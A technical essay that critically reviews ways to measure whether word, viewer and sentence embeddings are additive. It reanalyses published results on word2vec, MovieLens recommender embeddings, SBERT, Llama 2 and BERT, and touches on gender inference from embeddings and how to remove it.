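The normalised cosine falls by half across the three rows, although the attributes predict the deviations equally well in all of them. It is a big improvement on the raw cosine, but two models with different shared directions can get different normalised scores even when their predictions are equally good. Centring therefore seems the better default.

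*Beyond coauthorship* (2026) applied a stronger correction to embeddings of transportation papers. It subtracted the mean, removed the direction of greatest variance and rescaled each coordinate, which lowered the median cosine between two papers from 0.833 to −0.010. Subtracting the mean probably caused most of this drop, because that step alone brings the average dot product between different papers to about zero. The paper instead calls removing the top direction the decisive step, on the grounds that this direction encodes the mean.

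Centring doesn't help if a few directions dominate the deviations from the mean, because the cosine then mostly measures similarity along those directions. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text-embedding models. Cosine worked best for models that spread their variance evenly. For models with a few dominant directions, measures based on ranks or absolute differences did around 20% better on average, and scaling every vector to length 1 did not remove the effect.

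Cosine scores also need to be compared with a baseline. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) predicted the embeddings of compounds such as "bookstore" by adding the embeddings of their two words. The cosine between predicted and actual embeddings was 0.891 for BERT and 0.609 for OpenAI's model, so BERT looked much more additive. They then compared these cosines with those of random pairs of compounds, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. By this measure, OpenAI's model (0.819) looked more additive than BERT (0.289).

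Random pairs are a lenient baseline, though. Adding two words averages out part of their deviations, so even the sum of two wrong words is closer to a typical compound than another random compound is. With $M=D$ and unrelated deviations, the cosine would be 0.58 for the sum and 0.50 for the random compound. Sums of wrong words would be a fairer baseline. The divergence also can't rank the better models, because their scores all lie between 0.818 and 0.832, close to the maximum. Judging by the scores, the measure is probably the square-root version, which can't exceed 0.833.

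### What averaging hides

Average embeddings of groups are easier to predict than embeddings of individuals, by an amount that depends on group size. Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 6,040 film viewers within 14 groups defined by gender and age, with a mean of about 431 viewers per group. Adding occupation produced 241 groups, with a mean of about 25 viewers.

Suppose a sum of attribute vectors explains a share $r$ of the variance among individuals, and the rest is independent from one person to the next. Averaging $n$ people leaves the attribute part unchanged and divides the variance of the rest by $n$. The share explained among group means is therefore

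$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)/n}=\frac{nr}{nr+1-r}.$$

If $r$ is only 2%, groups of 431 give $8.62/(8.62+0.98)$, or about 90%, while groups of 25 give $0.50/(0.50+0.98)$, or about 34%. The embeddings are the same in both cases, and the additive model is equally true of them.

The score for large groups can therefore be good even if the attributes predict almost nothing about an individual's embedding. If they explain 2% of the variance, the centred cosine between the prediction and an individual's embedding would be around 0.14. A poor score for small groups also doesn't prove that the attributes interact. Guo and colleagues retrieved the right group 79% of the time with 14 groups and 23% with 241, but the smaller groups have noisier means and there are 17 times as many candidates.

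Averaging also worsens the shared-direction problem because it shrinks the deviations from the common vector without changing the vector itself. The shuffled cosines in these two experiments were already between 0.96 and 0.99.

Averaging is still valid, because interactions between the labelled attributes don't cancel out within a group, so large groups are a good place to look for them. But the result is about averages, and an analyst should also report how noisy they are, for example by splitting each group at random and checking how well the mean of one half predicts the mean of the other. If the halves differ as much as the predicted and true means do, the additive model may be as good as the data allow.

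### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a more general version of the fit. Each item comes with a tree that shows how its parts combine. The analyst chooses a distance $\delta$ and a rule for combining two vectors, then searches for the vectors $\eta$ of the basic parts that best reproduce the embeddings. The tree reconstruction error (TRE) is the average distance that remains:

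$$\text{TRE}=\min_\eta\ \frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\delta\bigl(u_i,\ \hat f_\eta(t_i)\bigr),$$

where $\hat f_\eta(t_i)$ is the result of combining the part vectors according to item $i$'s tree $t_i$. If the rule is addition and $\delta$ is squared distance, this is the ordinary least-squares error of $AX\approx U$, averaged over items.

Rules other than addition are useful when order matters. A green square with a blue triangle and a green triangle with a blue square have the same four attributes, so addition gives them the same embedding. In one experiment, Andreas combined $\theta$ and $\theta'$ as $P\theta+Q\theta'$, fitting the matrices $P$ and $Q$ along with the part vectors. An attribute matrix can also handle this example if each attribute has a separate column for each object, such as "first object green" and "second object green".

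Andreas shows that if every item has its own tree and the rule can be any function, a rule that lists the right answer for each pair of inputs always brings the error to zero. The analyst therefore has to restrict the rule in advance, and a low error is evidence only relative to that restriction.

TRE can also be low for embeddings that carry no information about the input. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks in which a speaker described objects to a listener. Lower TRE was correlated with a smaller gap between training and test performance ($r=0.50$), but also with lower performance overall ($r=0.57$), largely because some speakers sent the same message for every object, and a constant message is trivial to reconstruct. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides TRE by its value for randomly assigned attributes, which corrects for embeddings that are easy to reconstruct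 from any labels. Shuffling the true labels, as in the permuted baseline, would be stricter.

TRE has the advantage of scoring single items as well as whole datasets. For two-word phrases, Andreas fitted word vectors under addition and compared each phrase's error with human ratings of how literal the phrase is. As expected, more literal phrases tended to have lower errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.34). "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest.

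TRE differs from leave-one-out reconstruction mainly in that it measures error on the same items it was fitted on. Andreas describes it as a training loss. For a table with high leverage, such as the 14 groups of viewers, the fitted error can be much smaller than the error on a new combination.

Another method takes the vectors for the parts from the model itself and fits only the rule for combining them, as *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) does for phrases in language models. Nagar and colleagues compared several such rules. Across three modern embedding models, plain addition reached an average cosine of 0.77, and ridge regression, which passes each word's vector through a fitted matrix, reached 0.87. This method can't be used for an attribute like "under 18", which has no embedding of its own, so its vector has to come from the fit.

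### Working out why a prediction failed

Held-out prediction detects the lookup table and the faint attribute, both of which get perfect CCA scores. But when a prediction fails, the score alone doesn't show whether the attributes interact, the labels omit something important, or the data are noisy.

Splitting the groups in half helps to measure noise. To test for interactions, an analyst can add a column for a pair of attributes, such as "woman and under 18", and check whether the held-out error falls. This works only if the pair also occurs in groups that were not held out. Each gender-and-age pair appears in just one of the 14 groups, so leaving out that group removes all the evidence about the pair. If occupation is included as well, the same pair can appear in several groups, and the analyst can estimate its vector from the ones that remain.

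A successful prediction doesn't establish that the labelled attributes are the real parts of the embedding. Replacing the "student" and "under 25" vectors with their sum and difference would give the same predictions. Also, if nearly all students in the data are young, the "student" vector may contain much of the effect of being young. The predictions would then look good for other young students but could be badly wrong for a 60-year-old student.

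## Results for word vectors and for film viewers

An early use of CCA on embeddings was to predict which word vectors would work well in practice. In 2016, Tsvetkov and colleagues introduced QVEC-CCA, named after QVEC, the 2015 coordinate-matching score. QVEC-CCA is the first canonical correlation between a set of word vectors and a table of attributes. They used the 2015 table of 4,199 nouns and verbs with 41 categories of meaning, called supersenses, and a new table of 10,865 words with 45 parts of speech. The new table recorded how often each word appeared as each part of speech in hand-labelled text. "Spring", for example, scored 0.94 as a noun and 0.02 as a verb.

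They then used 21 sets of 300-dimensional vectors in five tasks and checked whether the sets with higher scores did better. The table shows the correlation between score and task performance across the 21 sets. The last column gives the correlation for the best of three older tests of whether words that people rate as similar have similar vectors.

| Task | Attributes | QVEC | QVEC-CCA | Best similarity test |
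|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting newsgroup posts by topic | Supersenses | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Detecting metaphors | Supersenses | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Judging film reviews | Supersenses | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Tagging parts of speech | Parts of speech | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Tagging parts of speech | Both tables | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Parsing sentences | Parts of speech | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
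| Parsing sentences | Both tables | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The weak result for tagging is odd, because the attributes were the same kind of tags that the task required. Across 21 sets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.43 to be significant at the 5% level, so 0.23 is compatible with no relationship. The sets may have differed too little in tagging accuracy for there to be much to predict. *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared six kinds of word vectors on tagging. All six had accuracies between 93.3% and 94.5%, and no test of the vectors themselves predicted the differences well.

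Adding the supersenses to the parts of speech raised the correlation with parsing from 0.50 to 0.63. Tsvetkov and colleagues say this is because parsing also depends on meaning, such as which nouns make sense as the subject of a verb. That is plausible, but the combined table contains only words that appear in both original tables, so the words changed along with the columns. The correlation for the older QVEC fell slightly, and one of the similarity tests, which uses no attributes, correlated with parsing more strongly than either score.

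The 21 sets are also less varied than their number suggests, because 15 of them come from five word2vec variants, each trained three times. In the 2015 results of Tsvetkov and colleagues, ten of eleven sets had accuracies between 76% and 81% at judging film reviews, so QVEC was predicting fairly small differences. (The table gives the eleventh as 90.0%, which must be a misprint, because the paper ranks it below a set with 81.2%.) The rank correlation between QVEC and accuracy on film reviews also depended on the length of the vectors. It was 0.78 for 300 dimensions but 0.32 for 50.

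Wang and colleagues tested QVEC on 16 sets of vectors and concluded that it was not a good evaluator, which they blamed on the quality of the handmade attribute table. They didn't test QVEC-CCA. QVEC scores are comparable only between vectors of the same length, but they trained each model with its default settings, which may have produced vectors of different lengths.

### What word2vec picks up about suffixes

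In 2023, Guo and colleagues ran CCA on the word2vec vectors of 15,342 words and a table of their 81 suffixes. In each of the first 20 components, the true labels gave a higher correlation than any of 50 shuffles of the labels. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because noise in a table of this size produces a correlation of at most about 0.21.

This is surprising because word2vec doesn't use the spelling of words. It treats "weightily" as a single unit, with no more built-in connection to "weightiness" than to "banana". Any information about suffixes has to come from the neighbouring words. Most words ending in "-ly" are adverbs and most ending in "-ness" are abstract nouns, so they occur in different places in a sentence, and word2vec can learn from that difference.

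The CCA score may therefore reflect grammar more than suffixes. One could check by fitting a linear function that detects "-ly" and applying it to "often" and "soon", which are adverbs without the suffix. If the function gave them high scores, it would be detecting adverbs. This distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the vectors contain grammatical information, but it does matter for the claim that a word's vector is the sum of its root and its suffixes.

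### Comparing word2vec with WordNet

To test for meaning, Guo and colleagues used CCA to compare word2vec vectors with embeddings they had trained on WordNet facts such as "the hypernym of land reform is reform", where a hypernym is a more general term. Each fact has a head $h$, a relation $r$ and a tail $t$, and training adjusts their vectors to bring $h+r$ close to $t$. The comparison covered 25,781 words that had both a 300-number word2vec vector and a 20-number WordNet vector. The true pairing again gave higher correlations than the shuffled ones.

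Word2vec was trained on news text and the WordNet embeddings on a database that lexicographers compiled, so the agreement is evidence that word2vec contains some of the same information. It can't show which information, because neither table has named columns. The strongest component might separate animals from tools, or it might only separate nouns from verbs, which WordNet's hypernym links don't connect.

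A weak correlation would have been even harder to interpret, because either set of embeddings could have caused it. When Guo and colleagues used the WordNet embeddings to complete facts held out of training, the right answer was among the top ten only 43% of the time, so the embeddings had missed much of WordNet. Word2vec has one vector for each spelling, so it merges word senses that WordNet separates.

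Additive reconstruction isn't possible here either, at least in the usual sense, because there are no attribute vectors to add. The supersense table of Tsvetkov and colleagues seems a better choice for both steps because its columns have names, so one could test whether "animal" and "food" have their own vectors.

### Rebuilding 278 words

The reconstruction test for word2vec used 278 long words, such as "sentimentalizing" and "weightlessness". Guo and colleagues described each word by its root and suffixes in a 45-column table, and predicted each word's vector from the other 277 words.

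The mean cosine between the predicted and real vectors was 0.44, higher than in any of 100 shuffles. The real vector was among the ten nearest candidates 33% of the time, compared with at most about 8% for shuffled labels and 3.6% for random guessing. The loss was 38.85, only 12% below the lowest loss from any shuffle. Guo and colleagues reported nearly the same numbers in 2025 and acknowledged they are low.

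With a cosine of 0.44, the vector predicted from the root and suffixes would account for only $0.44^2$, or about 19%, of the squared length of the real vector, even if it were scaled to the best possible length. The other four fifths come from the part of the real vector that is perpendicular to the prediction.

The retrieval score may also overstate how much the suffixes contribute. Nine of the 278 words come from "sentiment", including "sentimentalist", "sentimentality" and "sentimentally". All nine fit within a top ten, so a prediction with the right root but the wrong suffixes could count as a hit. Predicting each word from its root alone, or measuring Hits@1 within each word family, would show how much the suffixes add.

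The table also seems to be missing some roots. Guo and colleagues mention 17 suffixes, which leaves 28 columns for roots, but their published list contains many more roots than that. Perhaps only roots with at least three words got a column, in line with a filter that the 2023 paper describes. "Quizzically" and "satanically" are each the only word with their root, so the table would then describe both by the same suffixes alone, and the model would predict almost the same vector for both. The low scores would partly reflect missing roots, and would be weaker evidence about whether word2vec is additive.

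Another possible reason is that words like "decimalization" are rare, so word2vec has few examples to learn their vectors from. Noise in these vectors would lower the cosine even if the structure were perfectly additive. A fairer test might compare the longer words with common words that have one suffix each, such as "quickly" and "kindness".

FastText, a relative of word2vec, builds each word's vector by averaging vectors for short sequences of letters. This makes the vectors additive by construction, although the parts are letter sequences and not roots and suffixes. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, FastText still did worse than the standard version of word2vec, solving 58% of grammatical analogies and 19% of analogies about meaning, compared with 67% and 78% for word2vec. Building a vector from parts of a word's spelling evidently doesn't make it additive over the word's meaning.

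### From ratings to embeddings of viewers

The film data come from MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about one million ratings that 6,040 people gave to roughly 3,900 films. Ratings run from 1 to 5 stars, and about 96% of possible viewer–film pairs have no rating. The collection also lists each person's gender, age band and occupation. Guo and colleagues used these only after training, as the attribute matrix.

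Training treats each rating as a fact that links a viewer $h$ to a film $t$ through a relation $r$, with one relation for each number of stars. A scoring function measures how well the three fit together. The studies mention two:

$$S_{\text{DistMult}}=\sum_k h_k\,r_k\,t_k,\qquad S_{\text{TransE}}=\lVert h+r-t\rVert .$$

DistMult multiplies the three vectors coordinate by coordinate, and a high score means a good fit. TransE adds the rating vector to the viewer vector and measures the distance from the sum to the film vector, so a low score means a good fit. The program starts from random vectors and adjusts them to make true facts more probable than invented ones. To predict a rating, it turns the scores for the five possible ratings into probabilities and takes the average rating, weighted by probability. In 2023, with DistMult, the typical error on ratings held back from training was 0.88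 stars, compared with 1.26 for untrained vectors.

The way TransE is trained suggests why group averages might be additive. Each rating pulls the viewer's vector toward $t-r$, the film's vector minus the rating's vector. If this were the only influence and distances were squared, the viewer's vector would end up at the average of those points. The average for women under 18 would then depend only on which films they watch and how they rate them. The effects of gender and age would add up if men and women differed in their viewing and ratings in the same way at every age. Real training also pushes viewers' vectors away from invented facts, so this is only an approximation.

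### Finding gender and age in the ratings

In the first few components, the CCA correlations were about three times the shuffled ones. Guo and colleagues found that the correlations were about 1.5 times as high after 300 passes through the data as after 5. The tables are the same size at both stages, so the noise level is the same, and the increase means that the embeddings came to contain more demographic information as the model learned to predict ratings. If the first correlation was around 0.4 after 300 passes, it was around 0.27 after 5, and the variance shared with the attributes more than doubled.

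In an appendix to the 2025 paper, they also tried to interpret the components. They noted that "female" and the age band starting at 18 have positive weights in the second component, and linked them to coordinates 34 and 10 of the embedding. This seems to suggest that young women have something in common. But because the two gender columns always add up to 1, a positive weight for "female" is meaningful only in comparison with the weight for "male".

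The clearest evidence about individuals comes from ordinary classifiers, which Guo and colleagues, in *EXTRACT*, trained on 80% of a balanced sample and tested on the rest. The classifiers identified gender with 73% accuracy, younger viewers with about 72%, older viewers with 68% and occupation with 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Unlike the CCA scores, these accuracies were measured on people held out of training, so overfitting doesn't inflate them.

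An accuracy of 73% leaves a lot of doubt about any one viewer. About 28% of the viewers in MovieLens 1M are women. If the classifier is equally accurate for both genders, only about half of the viewers it labels as women are women.

### Rebuilding the average viewer

The 2023 reconstruction test used the average embeddings of the 14 gender-and-age groups, and then of the 241 groups that also share an occupation. (With 21 occupations there are 294 possible combinations, but not all of them occur in the data.)

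| Result in 2023 | Gender and age, 14 groups | With occupation, 241 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, true labels | 0.47 | 17.87 |
| Loss, shuffled labels | 1.11–2.11 | 18.90–19.56 |
| Cosine, true labels | 99.8% | 97.1% |
| Cosine, shuffled labels | 96.5–99.0% | 96.2–96.8% |
| Retrieval, true labels | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Retrieval, shuffled labels | 0.00–0.14 | 0.00–0.08 |

Shuffled labels gave cosines of up to 99.0%, so the loss is more informative than the cosine. The loss was 58% below that of the best shuffle with gender and age, but only 5% below with occupation. The retrieval score of 0.79 means the prediction was closest to the right group in 11 of 14 cases.

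*EXTRACT* doesn't mention leaving groups out of the fit, but *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding* reports the same numbers for 14 groups and describes them as leave-one-out results. The shuffled scores suggest that this is right, because shuffled labels never retrieved more than two groups. If the groups had stayed in the fit, their high leverage would have let even shuffled labels retrieve many of them.

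The 2025 paper repeats the test on 14 groups and reports a loss of 0.04, a cosine of 0.97 and a Hits@1 of 0.94. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because, according to the main text, the embeddings use TransE, while the 2023 study used DistMult. However, an appendix lists DistMult, and the rating accuracy figures are the same as in 2023, so it isn't entirely clear which embeddings the 2025 paper used. A Hits@1 of 0.94 is impossible for a single run with 14 groups, since 13 correct answers would give 0.93 and 14 would give 1, so it may be an average over several runs.

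The cosine was lower than in 2023, but retrieval was better. This can happen because the cosine depends heavily on what all the groups have in common. However, the retrieval scores, 0.79 and 0.94, differ by only about two groups out of 14, which is too little to conclude that TransE produces more additive embeddings.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the additive relationships generalise to new users, but they tested the average of a new group, which can be predictable even when individuals are not.

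### Why occupation made the result worse

Noisier averages and more candidates probably explain much of the drop in retrieval, but occupation may also have little to do with taste in films. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) tried to infer the same three attributes from the films that a system recommended to each MovieLens viewer. The best accuracies were 76% for gender, 47% for age band and 21% for occupation. Always guessing the most common answer in the full dataset would give about 72%, 35% and 13%. If the study didn't balance its test data, the gain over guessing was 12 points for age, 8 for occupation and 4 for gender. Occupation is therefore hard to infer, but the lists contain some information about it.

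The retrieval score also shows that the occupation vectors helped. The model found about 55 of the 241 groups. Without occupation, it would make almost the same prediction for female lawyers and female artists of the same age, so it could find at most about 14, or 6%.

This doesn't rule out interactions. Limiting the test to groups with, say, at least 50 viewers would make them easier to distinguish from noise.

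### Privacy, and removing what the embeddings reveal

Deleting the gender column from a database doesn't keep users' gender private if someone has the embeddings and knows the gender of some users, because they could train a classifier on those users and apply it to the rest. According to *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025), earlier work had already inferred gender from ratings with 80% accuracy, so the risk exists without embeddings. Embeddings make it easier to overlook, because a list of 50 numbers doesn't look like personal data. The study of recommendation lists suggests that an outsider may not need the embeddings to infer gender.

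In the doctoral thesis *Embedding Relational Representations* (2025), Guo warns that this could lead to bias and loss of privacy. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) raises concerns about newer recommenders that use embeddings from language models, which can reveal more than they should.

*EXTRACT* tests some ways of removing the information. The simplest is to find the direction $\hat b$, scaled to length 1, that best separates men from women, and subtract each viewer's component along it:

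$$u_{\text{new}}=u-(u\cdot\hat b)\,\hat b .$$

A new classifier can often predict gender from another direction, so Guo and colleagues repeated the removal ten times. Accuracy for gender fell from 73% to 54%, close to guessing, and the rating error rose from 0.88 to 0.93 stars. When they removed age, accuracy fell only from 72% to 62%, while the error rose to 1.01 stars, losing about a third of the improvement over untrained vectors. The error probably rose more for age because the directions that separate younger from older viewers also reflect what they like to watch.

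Two earlier methods that change the training did slightly better for gender, with accuracies of 53% and 50% and a rating error of 0.92 for both. Subtraction has the advantage of working on existing embeddings. However, Guo and colleagues tested the result only with linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might still recover gender from what is left.

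## Results for sentence embeddings

An experimenter can write sentences for every combination of attributes instead of relying on the combinations that happen to occur. In 2023, Guo and colleagues combined ten subjects, ten verbs and ten objects into 1,000 sentences like "The cat sat on the mat". The articles and prepositions followed one pattern, and the model split every sentence into seven tokens, which were words and punctuation marks. They embedded the sentences with SBERT, a version of the language model BERT trained further to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The attribute matrix had 30 columns, one for each subject, verb and object.

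In the leave-one-out test, the predictions had a mean cosine similarity of 98.44% with the real embeddings. The real embedding was the nearest of all 1,000 candidates to the prediction in 99.5% of cases. With shuffled labels, this figure never exceeded 0.4%.

### How additive a simple sentence is

The errors suggest that these embeddings are further from perfectly additive than the cosine makes them look. The squared error was 100.14 with the true labels and at least 335.65 with shuffled ones. Shuffled labels explain almost nothing in a table of this size, so the true labels explain roughly 70% of the variance among the sentences.

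The other 30% must be interaction between the attributes, because the three attributes determine the whole sentence and SBERT always gives the same sentence the same embedding. This rules out unlabelled content and noise, which could also explain the remainder in most data. The errors and the cosine together also suggest that shuffled labels would reach a cosine of about 0.95, because the sentences are so alike. Most of the 98.44% therefore comes from what all 1,000 sentences have in common.

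Retrieval can be nearly perfect despite this much interaction. If the total variance is scaled to 1, the prediction lies at a squared distance of about 0.3 from the right sentence. If subjects, verbs and objects matter equally, the prediction lies at a squared distance of about 0.8 from a sentence with one different word, so the right sentence is usually the closest by a wide margin.

The design also leaves out a difficult case, where the same noun is the subject of one sentence and the object of another, because its 30 components are all distinct. The experiment therefore can't show whether a sum of parts would distinguish "The dog chased the cat" from "The cat chased the dog".

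The discussion section of the same paper gives much lower figures for what appears to be the same experiment, a cosine of 77% that falls to 64% for sentences left out of the fit, and doesn't explain the difference. These two figures can't both come from the thousand sentences, because leaving one out barely changes the fit and would lower a cosine of 77% only to about 75%. A fall to 64% would require a leverage of about 0.18, but the leverage here is 0.028. The lower figures may come from a smaller set. The paper credits its chart of the higher results to *On Compositionality in Data Embedding*, the group's first paper on these tests, so 98.44% seems the safer figure for this experiment.

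### Requests to a digital assistant

The 2025 study by Guo and colleagues uses more natural sentences, taken from the test set of Schema-Guided Dialogue, a Google dataset of conversations with digital assistants. For example, a request for an adventure film at a named cinema in Newark has the labels "location", "theater name" and "genre". There are 2,458 sentences and 47 labels, and each sentence has 3.16 labels on average.

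These attributes are much coarser than the words in the first experiment. The "Location" attribute is 1 whether the sentence mentions Newark or London, so its vector can only represent what requests with a location have in common. The reconstruction uses 90 group averages, each taken over a mean of 27 sentences.

Guo and colleagues compared three models. The first was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small SBERT model different from the one in the 2023 experiment. The second was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which they call GPT. The third was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta built to generate text. To get a sentence embedding from Llama 2, they averaged its vectors for all the tokens in the sentence.

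The SBERT model dates from 2021, Llama 2 from 2023 and OpenAI's model from January 2024, so the results may not describe current embedding models.

In the CCA step, the SBERT and OpenAI embeddings correlated more strongly with the true labels than with shuffled ones, although noise alone would produce high correlations in data tables of these sizes. The next table shows the reconstruction results, including the normalised cosine, which corrects for the shuffled score.

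| Model | Cosine, true labels | Cosine, shuffled | Normalised cosine | Hits@5, true labels | Hits@5, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.564 | 0.59 | 0.041 |
| OpenAI | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.556 | 0.57 | 0.040 |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.651 | 0.52 | 0.047 |

The true labels improve Llama's cosine less than that of the other two models, as Guo and colleagues write. The difference is 0.12 for Llama and 0.29 for SBERT. But Llama's shuffled score is already 0.815, which leaves little room for improvement, and Llama ranks first by normalised cosine. Guo and colleagues recommend this measure for fair comparisons in their appendix, but apply it only to layers and training stages.

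Llama has the lowest Hits@5, at about 47 of the 90 groups, compared with 53 for SBERT. That six-group gap could easily be due to chance, and the normalised cosine depends partly on how much all the embeddings have in common, so neither measure ranks the three models reliably.

### A stricter baseline than shuffling

Shuffled labels are also a rather weak baseline here. Each fit estimates up to 47 attribute vectors from only 89 group averages, so the average leverage can be as high as 0.52. With shuffled labels, the estimated vectors are mostly noise, which makes the predictions noisy. Always predicting the mean of the other groups would avoid this noise.

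We can estimate how well the mean would do. At a leverage of about one half, the noise in a shuffled prediction is about as large as a typical group's deviation from the mean. The shuffled cosine is then roughly that of two unrelated items, $M/(M+D)$, and the cosine for the mean is its square root:

| Model | Shuffled labels | Mean of the other groups (estimate) | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
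| OpenAI | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The true labels still do better, but by much less than the comparison with shuffled labels suggests. Noise in the attribute vectors also makes predictions from the true labels worse, so the smaller margin doesn't mean that the embeddings are barely additive. More combinations would improve both the estimates and the test.

Retrieval is better evidence in this case. If every prediction were the mean, at most 5 of the 90 groups could be among the five candidates nearest their prediction. With the SBERT predictions, 53 were. Errors in the labels probably explain some of the failures. Guo and colleagues mention that the name of a theatre can reveal its location.

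### Does training make embeddings more additive?

To see how additivity develops during training, Guo and colleagues used the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models trained from different random starts and saved at several stages. Their sentence embedding was the vector for the special marker that BERT puts at the start of every text. The labels and the 90 groups were the same as before.

| Training steps | Cosine, true labels | Cosine, shuffled | Normalised cosine | Hits@5 | Squared error |
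|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 29.4 |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 65.5 |
| 40,000 | 0.877 | 0.772 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 62.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 47.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 21.2 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 21.1 |

Guo and colleagues conclude from the raw cosine and the squared error that compositionality increases steadily with training. Between 20,000 and two million steps, the raw cosine rose from 0.88 to 0.95. But the shuffled cosine also rose, from 0.77 to 0.91, which suggests that the embeddings were mostly becoming more alike.

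The squared error is no better a guide to compositionality, because it depends on how far apart the embeddings are. It was 29.4 before any training, lower than at 20,000, 40,000 or 100,000 steps, but that doesn't mean the untrained network was more compositional than the network at those steps.

The normalised cosine jumps from 0.02 to 0.47 in the first 20,000 steps (1% of training), then moves between 0.46 and 0.52 with no clear trend. Hits@5 starts at 0.44 and ends at 0.48, a difference of about four groups out of 90. Its highest values come at 20,000 and 100,000 steps. The improvement as a percentage of the shuffled score falls from 13.8% at 20,000 steps to 4.9% at the end.

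The tables support an early jump in the cosine results, but not a steady rise. Each stage has only one figure, with no measure of spread. Running the test on several of the copies would show how much of the later change is due to chance.

Even the early jump should be interpreted with some caution. By the rough estimate from the previous section, always predicting the mean would score about 0.95 after two million steps, practically the same as using the true labels. The cosine is therefore weak evidence that these embeddings are additive. The main evidence is retrieval, which was almost as good before training.

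### How an untrained network passes the retrieval test

Embeddings from a network with random weights give a surprisingly high Hits@5 of 0.44. With shuffled labels, the same embeddings give 0.04, so the result isn't luck.

Even an untrained BERT starts with the same random vector for a given word, such as "movie", in every sentence. The Transformer's attention step then mixes the vectors of the different tokens. With random weights, attention probably gives all the tokens similar influence, so the marker's vector contains something like an average of the word vectors.

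An average of word vectors is additive almost by definition. People who ask about a theatre and a film genre tend to use words like "movie" and "playing", whatever else they ask for. Each label therefore has its own typical vocabulary, and adding the label vectors roughly combines their vocabularies. The sum can identify the right group even though the vectors don't reflect meaning.

The differences between groups are tiny in the untrained network, which is why shuffled labels also give a cosine of 0.988. But retrieval depends only on which candidate is nearest, so it works equally well for tiny and large differences.

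The results for SBERT support this explanation. Guo and colleagues repeated the test on each layer of the model. Their table has seven rows for a model with six layers, so the first row, layer 0, must be the input before any attention. Averaging over the tokens at layer 0 gives an average of word vectors, adjusted slightly for the words' positions. Its Hits@5 is 0.59, the same as for the finished embedding.

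A useful extra baseline would be to run the same test with each embedding replaced by counts of the words in its sentence. If the word counts also retrieved half of the groups, Hits@5 would mostly be measuring shared vocabulary. The additive model would still describe the embeddings correctly, but the result would be weak evidence of what the network had learned.

### The drop at the last layer

| SBERT layer | Cosine, true labels | Cosine, shuffled | Normalised cosine | Hits@5 |
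|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.937 | 0.867 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.940 | 0.833 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The raw cosine barely changes from layer 1 to layer 5 and then falls from 0.94 to 0.78. Guo and colleagues describe this as an abrupt drop in compositionality and suggest that the last layer specialises in the task the model was trained for.

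Much of the fall occurs simply because the embeddings have much less in common at the last layer, where the shuffled cosine drops even more, from 0.83 to 0.49. This is expected for SBERT, whose training pushes the final embeddings of unrelated sentences apart. After normalisation, the fall is only from 0.66 to 0.56, which returns the last layer to about the level of layer 2. Hits@5 falls by about three groups.

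A moderate drop remains, and specialisation could explain it largely without interactions. A model for comparing sentences has to distinguish a request for a cinema in Newark from one for a cinema in London, even though both have the same labels. The more the last layer emphasises such details, the more the embeddings vary within a group and the noisier the group averages become. Splitting each group in half and comparing the two averages at every layer would test this.

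The normalised cosine rises at every layer from the input to layer 5, a pattern that is not visible in the raw cosine. The paper's claim that additivity peaks in the middle-to-late layers therefore holds up better than its claim about training, although the claim about layers rests on a single six-layer model.

### Compound words and two-word phrases

Nagar and colleagues tested shorter texts with somewhat larger models. Their test of compounds like "bookstore" used 8,956 English words and four models: BERT and embedding services from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. They also combined 25 adjectives with 25 nouns to make 625 phrases, including ordinary ones like "red ball" and unlikely ones like "metal papaya".

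| Model | Compounds, addition | Compounds, ridge regression | Adjective and noun, addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.921 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.893 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.703 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.838 |

These are raw cosines, so they can be used to compare rules within one model but not to rank the models. Weighting the two words differently hardly improved on plain addition, and multiplying their vectors coordinate by coordinate gave cosines near zero or below.

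Ridge regression did best for every model, but part of its advantage may come from overfitting. The paper mentions separate training and test data only for a small neural network, which did no better than ridge regression on any model. Ridge regression's advantage was largest with OpenAI's vectors, where it used 6,144 input numbers to fit 8,956 compounds.

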